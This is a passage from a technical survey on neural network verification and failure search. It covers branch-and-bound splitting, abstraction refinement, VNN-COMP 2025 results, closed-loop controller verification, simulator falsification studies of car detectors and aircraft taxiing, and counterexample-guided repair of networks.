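The order of the splits matters. Splitting first at 0.5 lets the verifier drop three quarters of the range at once. Splitting first at 0.8 gives a linear bound of −0.1 on both sides, so it can drop neither side. A lookahead strategy tries several splits, compares their bounds and keeps the best one. Davis et al. (2026) added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, another verifier, and report consistently shorter verification times in both. The trial splits take extra computation, but they can also yield facts that help later in the search.

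Cutting the range of x and deciding whether a ReLU is active amount to the same thing when a network has one input, but they are very different for an image. Halving each of five input ranges makes 32 boxes, while halving each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 ranges makes 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Splitting on ReLUs must end, because a network has finitely many and is linear once all are decided. The method is therefore complete in principle, though it usually runs out of time before it finishes.

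### False alarms and abstraction refinement

A negative lower bound is not a counterexample. The −1.5 above came from a combination of values that no input produces. A verifier that works on an approximation may also return a spurious counterexample, as in Clarke and colleagues' traffic light example. Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), uses spurious counterexamples to refine the approximation.

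*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how CEGAR-NN applies the method to networks by merging neurons. CEGAR-NN first rewrites the network so that every hidden neuron pushes the output in one known direction, which can make the network up to four times larger. It then merges neurons that push the output the same way, choosing the new weights so that the merged network errs only on the pessimistic side.

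In the example, the first and third ReLUs both raise the margin. Replacing the pair with one term, 7.4·ReLU(x − 0.8), can only lower it. The merged network is

g(x) = 0.2 − 3.4·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 7.4·ReLU(x − 0.8).

If g had no counterexample, neither would f. But g is negative from about 0.56 to 1, so a solver might return x = 0.6, where g is −0.14. The real network's margin there is 0.5, so this is a false alarm, and CEGAR-NN would undo the merge and try again. If the solver had returned 0.8 instead, running the real network would have confirmed a genuine counterexample without any refinement. The merged network can also prove, with one ReLU fewer, that f has no counterexample for x between −1 and 0.5, because g is always 0.2 there.

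Early merged networks are crude and have many counterexamples, so running a slow solver on them wastes time. Zhao and colleagues attack each merged network with PGD and call the solver only when the attack finds nothing. On 90 tasks with the ACAS Xu networks, their version solved 62 within the time limit and CEGAR-NN solved 41. On the tasks that both solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds, which is still more than half an hour per task for networks of 300 neurons. None of the seven tools in the 2025 competition is described as merging neurons, and the best ones refine their bounds by splitting instead.

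### Attack first, then prove

Violations are common. In the 2025 competition, 42% of the tasks that α,β-CROWN solved ended in a counterexample. An attack often finds a violation in a fraction of the time that a proof takes, so several verifiers begin by searching for one. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of sample inputs. If none fails, it computes a rough bound on the outputs, then a tighter one, and finally does an exact calculation where the network is small enough. An engineer can do the same with separate tools by running PGD with restarts and sending a verifier only the cases where PGD finds no counterexample.

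The proof stage is needed because the attack misses some failures. One competition benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 50 tasks with counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. Among the verification tools, α,β-CROWN found all 50, NeuralSAT found 30, and CORA found none.

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and local optimisation. When it finds none, it reports that the specification holds, although a failed search doesn't prove this. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 1,080 tasks for sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported that 795 specifications hold. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the 1,080 tasks, so at most 433 specifications can hold, and SobolBox was wrong at least 362 times.

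For some tasks, neither the attack nor the verifier gives an answer. One benchmark with small vision transformers leaves out tasks that a simple bound could prove and nearly all those for which 100 steps of PGD with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Of the 200 tasks that remained, α,β-CROWN proved 125 and found no counterexamples, so 75 stayed open.

### ACAS Xu, from days to two minutes

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used an SMT solver built for ReLU networks to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, including the "clear of conflict" rule given earlier. There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The networks have been the standard test for verifiers since then.

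The competition uses the same networks and properties. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. In 2025 each tool had 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47. Most of the counterexamples probably concern the "clear of conflict" rule, since Boetius and colleagues found 34 networks that violate it. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but better algorithms probably account for much of it, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor.

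### VNN-COMP 2025

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives every team machines of equal cost and a time limit for each task. In 2025 eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The regular track consisted of the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams voted for, and the extended track consisted of another nine.

A proof or a counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer costs 150, and a timeout earns nothing. A tool therefore needs 15 correct answers to make up for one error. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that really violates the specification. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and the others get a proportional score, so the maximum for the regular track is 1,600. The results for that track were:

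| Tool | Score | Claimed proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox entered only 9 of the 16 benchmarks and nnenum only 11, which lowers their scores. The organisers also rescored the results, accepting counterexamples that miss a violation by up to one millionth, because the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Under this scoring, NNV and nnenum swap places and the top four stay in order. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

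α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the regular track, or 95%. All 124 that it left open involve image classifiers. Its results on a selection of benchmarks from both tracks show how little the number of weights has to do with difficulty:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Conditional GANs | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% |
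| VGGNet-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85.0% |
| ReLUSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |

These shares don't estimate how often verification works in general. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude tasks that a simple bound could prove, which makes the shares lower than on unselected images. The conditional GAN tasks allow only small input ranges. NNV scored higher than α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, with claimed proofs for 190 of 200 tasks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 19 of those claims.

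Newer results may already exist. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the organisers would finalise and present the next results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026.

### What makes a network hard to verify

VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its tasks, though some allowed only one pixel to change. When the allowed change is small, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every permitted input, and the verifier only has to split on the rest. A larger ε, the bound on the change, leaves more ReLUs to split on, and each one can double the number of cases.

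The ReLUSplitter benchmark tests the effect of undecided ReLUs by rewriting the network in an existing task so that it has more of them but computes the same outputs. The task becomes harder, even though the specification is just as true or false as before. An engineer who wants a proof can therefore gain a lot by changing how she trains the network, for example by training on the verifier's own bounds.

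More computing power is of limited help because the number of parts can double with each ReLU that is split. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of parts at once on one graphics processor. Fully splitting just 15 ReLUs produces 32,768 parts. The verifier succeeds on larger networks only because its bounds eliminate most parts early. When the bounds are loose, there are too many parts for any processor to handle.

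Transformers add operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and their designers replaced one standard type of layer to make verification easier. Even so, more than a third of the tasks remained unresolved when each pixel could change by only one of the 255 brightness steps.

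### Neural controllers in a closed loop

A controller's output changes the situation it responds to next, so checking the network by itself is not enough. A verifier for the whole system starts from a box of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs, and then bounds where the vehicle could be at the next reading. The next round starts from the resulting set of states. Each set has to be slightly too large so that it leaves out no reachable state, and the excess can grow from round to round.

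*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such systems. In one, a car's neural cruise controller must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously rather than ten times a second, so it proved a slightly different claim. The same difference in timing applied to a pendulum, where immrax found a violation and the other three tools found a proof.

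Another system is a controller for vertical collision avoidance. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above another, descending towards it, and the two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach, a tool based on α,β-CROWN, obtained these results for two assumptions about how the pilot follows the advice:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
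|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Counterexample |
| 25.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 28.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |

An engineer can learn little about the network from the two fastest descents. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upward at a third of gravity, the most the benchmark allows. After two seconds the separation is still only 99.5 feet. No controller could satisfy the specification from that start, so the set of allowed starting states needs to change, and retraining would not help. At 22.5 feet per second a hard climb would have worked, so the counterexample suggests a problem with the advice or with the pilot's freedom in following it.

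How a controller is trained also has a large effect on these proofs. In a navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to prove that an ordinary controller does this, and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach proved it only for the second controller, in 7.6 seconds.

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Even at that size, long sequences of short steps are a problem. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds needs 500 steps, and CORA completed the proof only after each range of starting values was shrunk to 40% of its width. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking task, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of states that CORA computes grows too large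 to be useful. JuliaReach found a proof only for starting speeds limited to half the required range.

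## Searching a simulator for failures

A self-driving car in traffic involves camera images, networks with millions of weights, planning software, and other road users who react to the car. Nobody can write all of this as constraints that the solvers described above could handle, but an engineer can simulate it and use a falsifier to search for counterexamples.

### The falsification loop

Simulation-based falsification needs a simulator, a specification with a margin, and a list of scene parameters that the search may change. It repeats four steps:

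1. Choose values for the parameters, such as the time of day, the amount of rain and the moment when a pedestrian steps into the road.
2. Simulate the system in that scene.
3. Compute the margin from the recorded run, for instance as the robustness value of a temporal logic rule.
4. Store the values and the margin, and let an optimiser use them to choose the next scene.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented a toolkit that automates this loop. Engineers can describe scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which each program defines a probability distribution over scenes. In an aircraft study described below, for example, the program makes it rain in a third of the scenes, and only under clouds that can produce rain. Engineers can let an optimiser choose some parameters and sample the rest at random.

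### Choosing the next scene

Random sampling is the simplest search method and the baseline for the others. On the one-input example network, it needs 102 tests for a 95% chance of finding the failure.

Low-discrepancy sampling, often with the Halton sequence, spreads tests more evenly than random sampling does. On the range from −1 to 1, the simplest Halton sequence starts with 0, −0.5, 0.5, −0.75 and 0.25, and keeps filling the gaps. The 23rd value is 0.8125, where the network's margin is −0.05. After 63 tests the values are about 0.03 apart, so at least one must fall within any failing stretch 0.058 wide. This guarantee is of little use with many parameters, because covering 14 of them equally densely would take about 2 × 10²⁵ tests.

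Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest margins, and shifts the probability distribution towards them before drawing the next batch. Suppose it starts by sampling the example network's inputs uniformly, and keeps the quarter of each large batch with the lowest margins. The first batch leaves values near −1 and values between about 0.67 and 0.90. The second leaves only values between 0.73 and 0.85, so nearly half of the third batch are failures, compared with 2.9% of the first. If the first batch has only 20 values, there is an 8% chance that none lands between 0.67 and 0.90, and the search would then probably settle at −1, as PGD did. Narrowing the distribution can also make the search miss a different kind of failure elsewhere.

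Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the margins measured so far. The model predicts the margin for every untried scene, with an uncertainty, and the search tests a scene where the margin is likely to be low or is still very uncertain. Fitting the model takes time, so the method is better suited to slow simulations, where the extra time matters less. It works badly when the real margin changes more abruptly than the model allows. On the example network, tests at inputs −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 give margins of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. A smooth curve through these points has no dip at input 0.8, so the search would probably test near −1 first. VerifAI includes a Bayesian sampler, but neither the car-detector study nor the aircraft study below reports results for it.

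With a differentiable renderer, the search can also follow gradients, though this does not always find more failures than sampling. When Jain and colleagues attacked an image classifier this way, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to between 48.5% and 65.7%, depending on the attack. Random rotations of up to 43 degrees lowered it to 58.2%, and Halton sampling over the same range lowered it further than any of the attacks. The comparison is biased towards sampling, because the attacks aimed for small changes.

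### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search for low margins may return a crash that would almost never happen, such as a pedestrian sprinting backwards into the car. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable failure. In the example network, suppose inputs near 0 are the most common in use. The worst failure is at x = 0.8, but the most likely one is at about 0.767, where the margin has just reached zero.

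Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as

maximise the probability of the whole run, subject to the run ending in a failure.

A model of the environment gives each disturbance a a probability P(a), where a disturbance might be a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. Leaving out optional hints, its reward is

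- 0 when the run reaches a failure;
- −α, where α is very large, if time runs out without a failure;
- ln P(a) at every other step.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the likeliest gets the highest total. Suppose that one crash takes three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another takes a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. Their totals are −6.9 and −9.2, so the agent prefers the first crash even if the second happens at twice the speed. (The published formula subtracts the action term but recommends log P for it, which would reward unlikely disturbances, so anyone who implements it should check the sign.)

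Researchers first used the method on software for avoiding aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In Koren and colleagues' version, the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, and the agent controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Few early runs end in a collision, so the reward also penalises the final distance between pedestrian and car, which guides the agent towards a collision.

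If the agent finds the true optimum, no other failure is more likely. The total risk can still be much higher, because a thousand different crashes, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to one in a thousand. Koren and colleagues also warn that the agent may stop at a local optimum and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

The most likely failure may also be of little use to the engineer. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to return crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to repeat the same kind of crash. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

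Computing time is another obstacle because the agent needs many runs to learn. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found failures in a crude, fast simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

### A car detector with 14 scene parameters

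Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used the falsification loop to improve squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. Their image generator pastes one to three cars onto a picture of a road. It has 14 parameters, which set the background, the car models, each car's position, and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator places the cars, the correct boxes require no hand-labelling.

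Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds. Dreossi and colleagues counted an image as a counterexample if either was below 0.75. They trained the detector on 1,500 random images and tested it on another 750, where precision and recall were both 0.98. Then they collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four samplers, added half of each set to the original training images, and kept the other half for testing.

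The table gives precision and recall on an equal mix of the four test sets. The last column shows the average gain in precision across the four separate sets and the mixed one.

| Change to the training images | Precision | Recall | Average gain in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.763 | – |
| Ordinary augmentation (cropping, flipping, blurring) | 0.699 | 0.814 | 4.91 |
| Random counterexamples | 0.770 | 0.882 | 14.43 |
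| Halton counterexamples | 0.798 | 0.883 | 16.05 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 0.784 | 0.787 | 16.11 |
| Random counterexamples, kept dissimilar | 0.767 | 0.882 | 14.95 |

The mixed set, on which precision fell from 0.98 to 0.64, contains only images that the original detector got wrong. In a separate test, random sampling found 103 such images in 10,000 tries, so the fall doesn't mean that the detector fails on a third of all scenes. This selection also inflates the measured gains of every retrained detector, including the one with ordinary augmentation. The difference of about ten points between ordinary augmentation and counterexamples is therefore more informative than the gains. But the counterexamples were new images, whereas ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. Without a detector trained on 750 extra random images, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using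 failures and how much from having more data.

Halton sampling gave the best balance of the samplers. Cross-entropy sampling found the hardest images, on which the original detector's precision was only 0.37. Training on these images raised recall by an average of 6.18 points, less than half as much as training on the other counterexamples did.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the search and retraining several times with random sampling. Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision on the ordinary test images rose slightly over these rounds. They call the growing search time an informal measure of assurance. It shows only that failures became harder to find by random sampling. It isn't a proof, and it gives no information about scenes that the 14 parameters cannot describe.

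To speed up the search, they recorded the features of each counterexample in an error table. The most common car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When they searched only the kinds of scene that stood out in the table, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries instead of 103. Training on 250 of these images gave a precision of 0.766 on the mixed set, almost the same as training on 750 random counterexamples.

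Halton sampling found 287 counterexamples in 10,000 tries without an error table, so a simpler method could achieve much of the increase. But the paper reports 92 seconds per counterexample for Halton sampling and 30 for random sampling, which is hard to reconcile with these yields.

A car model may be common among the failures in the table only because it is common in all scenes, so an engineer should compare the failures with the passes. For numerical features such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues look for the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. They first explain that a large weight in that direction means the feature makes little difference to the failure, but then take large weights as signs that the detector is sensitive to the feature.

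All the images in the study are synthetic, so the results don't show whether the retrained detector would do better on real photographs. The study also doesn't compare its method with adversarial training, and a gradient attack might have improved the detector as much in the same computing time.

### An aircraft on a runway

Engineers can also run the falsification loop on a whole vehicle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI and Scenic to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and angle from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds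 and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

TaxiNet satisfied this specification in 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs in a flight simulator and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were common enough for random sampling to find them, so the main task was to explain them. Plots of the margin against each parameter showed poor results in the early morning, on clear afternoons, and around 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it.

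The afternoon failures were puzzling because the light was good. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle, and the system no longer failed on any of the counterexamples they had found, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller. Neither experiment would have been possible with a real aircraft.

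They then retrained the network on the same number of new images. The network satisfied the specification in 82% of runs when trained on images drawn at random from their Scenic program, and in 83% with Halton sampling. A training set with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway raised the figure to 86%, but performance elsewhere on the runway got worse.

Their appendix includes the control that the car-detector study lacks. They took the network that satisfied the specification in 82% of runs, added 20% more images and continued training. When the added images came from the general program, the network satisfied the specification in 85% of runs. The figure stayed at 82% with images from the failures that cross-entropy sampling had found, and fell to 73% with images of the crossing alone. For this network, ordinary images were more useful than counterexamples. Fremont and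 colleagues consider even the best result, with 14% of runs failing, clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### From the simulator to a test track

A counterexample in a simulator may not be one in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built a simulated copy of a California test site and had the car turn right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. In 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests, the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre.

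They ran seven of the tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy. The two tests that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 runs, and in one of these the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The five tests that had passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the other run, the dummy came within 1.94 metres of the car's centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

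The numbers are small, but they suggest that the simulator is a good guide to which tests are worth running. Choosing tests well matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. The simulator was much less accurate about the car's exact path. Even when Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the runs again with the pedestrian's recorded timing, the worst deviations from the real paths were about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. They conclude that simulation of this quality cannot yet provide guarantees about the real car.

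### Rare scenes from learned world models

A conventional simulator includes an overturned lorry only if someone adds one. A video world model is a network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next, given the current view and often the vehicle's actions. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) describes how engineers can use such models to generate rare or dangerous scenes for testing. Another survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), lists AccidentGen for accidents and Cosmos-Drive for rare driving scenes in general. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) includes generated videos of tigers and horses on the road.

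The Xiaomi model has a Fréchet video distance of 64.97 from a standard collection of real drives, lower than any of the models it was compared with. This metric compares the overall statistics of generated and real video, so it does not show that the generated tigers move realistically. As with GANs, a model can score well on average and still generate rare scenes poorly.

Tests that go beyond appearance give much worse results. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLens*, asked ten people to rate videos from published driving models, and the average scores were about 2 to 3 out of 10. They also let existing driving software steer inside five generated worlds. It completed between 7% and 14% of each route, and many runs ended with the car crashing or drifting off the road. They give no figure for the same software in a conventional simulator, so the software itself may have caused some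 of these failures. An engineer who used such a world for falsification would find plenty of crashes but couldn't easily tell whether the driving software or the generated video caused them.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured whether cars in generated videos move as real ones can. The researchers gave 12 models scenes such as emergency stops and lane changes, varying the vehicle, speed and tyre grip. They then recovered the car's motion from the videos each model generated. The best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6% of the reference videos' score for obeying and responding to physical conditions, and no other model exceeded 83%. During manoeuvres, DrivingWorld's cars stayed within the limits of tyre grip in 68.5% of frames, compared with 90.0% for the reference videos and 39.4% for the lowest-scoring model on this measure.

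Visual quality was a poor guide, since DrivingWorld ranked only ninth on it. The results may also be better than an engineer should expect on real roads, because the reference videos come from a simulator and 11 of the 12 models had extra training on the benchmark's own data.

Errors in grip affect a specification such as the braking rule. A generated car that stops faster than its tyres allow could keep its distance from every obstacle in the video, even though the real car would break the rule on a wet road. If the generated car stops too slowly, the search will return counterexamples that cannot happen. Before retraining on a failure from a world model, an engineer should reproduce it in a simulator with tested physics or on a track.

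## Retraining on stored counterexamples

Once an engineer has confirmed a counterexample, she has to change the network so that its output on that input is acceptable. Training on that one input is easy, but the retrained network may fail on an input that used to be safe, or on one very close to the repaired input. Counterexample-guided methods therefore keep every counterexample and check the whole specification again after each change.

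### The CEGIS loop for networks

CEGIS, which Solar-Lezama and colleagues used to fill holes in programs, alternates between a learner and a verifier. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) explains that the learner guesses a solution that works on a finite set of inputs, and the verifier checks the guess on every allowed input. If the verifier finds a counterexample, CEGIS adds it to the finite set and the learner guesses again. Abate admits that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier are an odd combination, but reports that they work well together on many different problems.

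For neural networks, the guess is a set of weights θ. Boetius and colleagues call this form of the loop counterexample-guided repair:

1. Find the weights that minimise J(θ) while keeping the margin at zero or above on every stored counterexample.
2. Run a verifier on the network with those weights.
3. If the verifier proves the specification, stop.
4. Otherwise, store the counterexample and go back to step 1.

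J can be the ordinary training loss, or the distance from the original weights if the engineer wants to change the network as little as possible.

The specification imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each allowed input, and step 1 enforces only the stored ones. Leaving out constraints can lower the minimum J but cannot raise it. So if the weights from step 1 satisfy all the constraints, no other weights that satisfy the specification have a lower J. Boetius and colleagues prove this, and also that if step 1 finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum of the full problem.

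Step 1 is hard for a network. Some methods add the counterexamples to the training set, which encourages the right outputs but doesn't guarantee them. Others train with explicit constraints or have a solver compute new weights. The car-detector study by Dreossi and colleagues used the loosest form of the loop, adding training images instead of constraints and using a sampler instead of a verifier.

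### Repairing the example network

The one-input example network fails around x = 0.8, where its margin is −0.1. Suppose that the engineer may change only the weight 3.4, which multiplies ReLU(x − 0.5), and wants to change it as little as possible. If w is the new weight, the margin at the stored counterexample is

0.2 + 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.3w = 0.92 − 0.3w.

A margin of exactly zero would need w ≈ 3.07. The specification requires more than zero, so she asks for some slack, say a margin of at least 0.14 at every stored counterexample. The nearest weight that provides this is 2.6. The network then changes as follows:

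| x | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Margin with 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

The table covers only five inputs, so the verifier has to check the rest. On the whole interval, the best linear lower bound is −0.25, which neither proves nor disproves the specification. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and 0.8 gives three pieces with lower bounds of 0.2, 0.14 and 0.14. All are positive, so the specification holds for every x from −1 to 1 and the loop stops after one repair.

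PGD training that always started its attack from x = 0 would have trained on x = −1 instead. All three ReLUs return zero there, so the margin is the constant 0.2 and the gradient for the weight 3.4 is zero. The training step could raise the constant but could not change the weight that causes the failure. Raising the constant by more than 0.1 would remove the failure at 0.8, but only by accident. With random starts, some attacks would end near 0.8, and training would probably fix the failure.

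### Differences from PGD training

The two methods have a common origin, since Boetius and colleagues count Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training among the early examples of repair that alternates between search and correction. The methods now differ in what the training step requires, which inputs it uses and when it stops.

PGD training minimises an average loss, so it can raise the loss on one input to lower it on others. Suppose a change to the weights raises the loss by 1 on one of 1,000 attacked inputs and lowers it by 0.002 on each of the other 999. The average falls, so the change counts as progress even if the network now fails on that one input. Repair treats stored inputs as hard constraints, so it rules out the change if the failing input is in the store. But the constraints may be impossible to satisfy together, or the optimiser may fail to find weights that satisfy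 them. In either case repair produces no network, whereas PGD training always produces one, though it may still fail on some inputs.

PGD training discards its attacked images after every batch. A later training step can undo an earlier improvement, and the engineer won't notice unless an attack finds the same weakness again. A stored counterexample stays in the training set for the rest of the repair. But it was a weak point of an older network, and the current network may be weakest somewhere else, so stored counterexamples can't replace a new search.

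PGD training runs for a fixed number of epochs, whereas repair ends only when the verifier finds a proof, which may take a long time or never happen. Each round of repair also needs at least one verifier run for every property. That is manageable for the ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but checking robustness around each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take at least 50,000 runs per round, many of which would time out.

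### Whether the loop must end

Nobody has proved that repair always ends for the networks and specifications that engineers use most. Boetius and colleagues settled several simpler and more general cases:

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Sure to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst | Yes |
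| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any, even a linear model | Any, even an interval | Any | No |

For a linear model, the worst input is always at a corner of the allowed set. The set has finitely many corners, and none can come up again once it is stored, so the verifier must eventually run out of counterexamples. The same argument works for a single neuron because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. This guarantee is useful for a box with five inputs, which has 32 corners, but not in practice for a CIFAR image, whose 3,072 inputs give 2^3,072 corners.

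One of their examples shows how the loop can run forever when the input is unbounded. A small ReLU network has one adjustable weight θ. For x ≥ −2 and θ ≥ 0, its margin is

ReLU(2 − θ) + ReLU(θ − x − 2) − 1,

and the loss to minimise is ReLU(2 − θ). Setting θ = 1 satisfies the specification for every x, at a loss of 1. But the loop may start at θ = 2, where the loss is 0 and the margin at x = 0 is −1. Raising θ to 3 repairs that input without increasing the loss, but then x = 1 fails. Raising θ to 4 repairs x = 1, and x = 2 fails. However many counterexamples the loop stores, a large enough θ satisfies them all at no loss, so it never tries θ = 1.

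That cannot happen in the same way when the inputs are bounded, because the counterexamples can't move arbitrarily far away. But the argument about corners doesn't apply either, because a network's worst input can be anywhere in the allowed set and can move whenever the weights change.

The verifier causes the problem in the last row of the table. Suppose that the margin is θ − x, where θ is a weight and x is between 0 and 1, and that the loop looks for the θ closest to zero. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and storing it gives θ = 1, which is a correct repair. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on. θ would then approach 1/2 and never reach the correct value of 1.

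The example network can get stuck in the same way. The SMT solver might return x = 0.78 instead of 0.8. Without slack, the smallest repair would lower the weight from 3.4 to about 3.26, which leaves a margin of −0.06 at 0.8. If the solver then returned 0.79, 0.795 and so on, the violation would roughly halve each time but never vanish. With a slack of 0.14, repairing the counterexample at 0.78 lowers the weight to about 2.76 and leaves a margin of 0.09 at 0.8, so one round is enough.

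Slack guarantees that the loop ends if the margin can't change too fast. If every stored counterexample must have a margin of at least s, and no network in the loop changes its margin by more than L per unit of distance, then any new counterexample must be more than s/L away from all the stored ones. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end. This argument requires a limit on L that holds in every round, and retraining must find weights that satisfy the constraints each time. Even then, the number of points that fit can be enormous when the network has many inputs. Boetius and colleagues assume neither slack nor a limit on L, and leave open why repair that uses the first counterexample found usually ends in practice.

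### The first counterexample or the worst one

In theory, it is better to store the worst counterexample than the first one found, but finding it takes longer. To test whether the extra time is worthwhile, Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier called ERAN to find the worst counterexample and compared it with a version that stopped at the first. The test cases included 50 repairs of a digit classifier, 34 of ACAS Xu networks, 100 of a small network that predicts collisions between particles, and 50 of networks that look up records in a database.

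On the digit and ACAS Xu networks, repair with the worst counterexample needed fewer rounds more often than repair with the first counterexample did. But each search for the worst counterexample took longer, and repair with the first usually finished sooner. On the two smaller kinds of network, the total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. Some repairs failed with either verifier, so these comparisons don't show how to fix the hardest cases.

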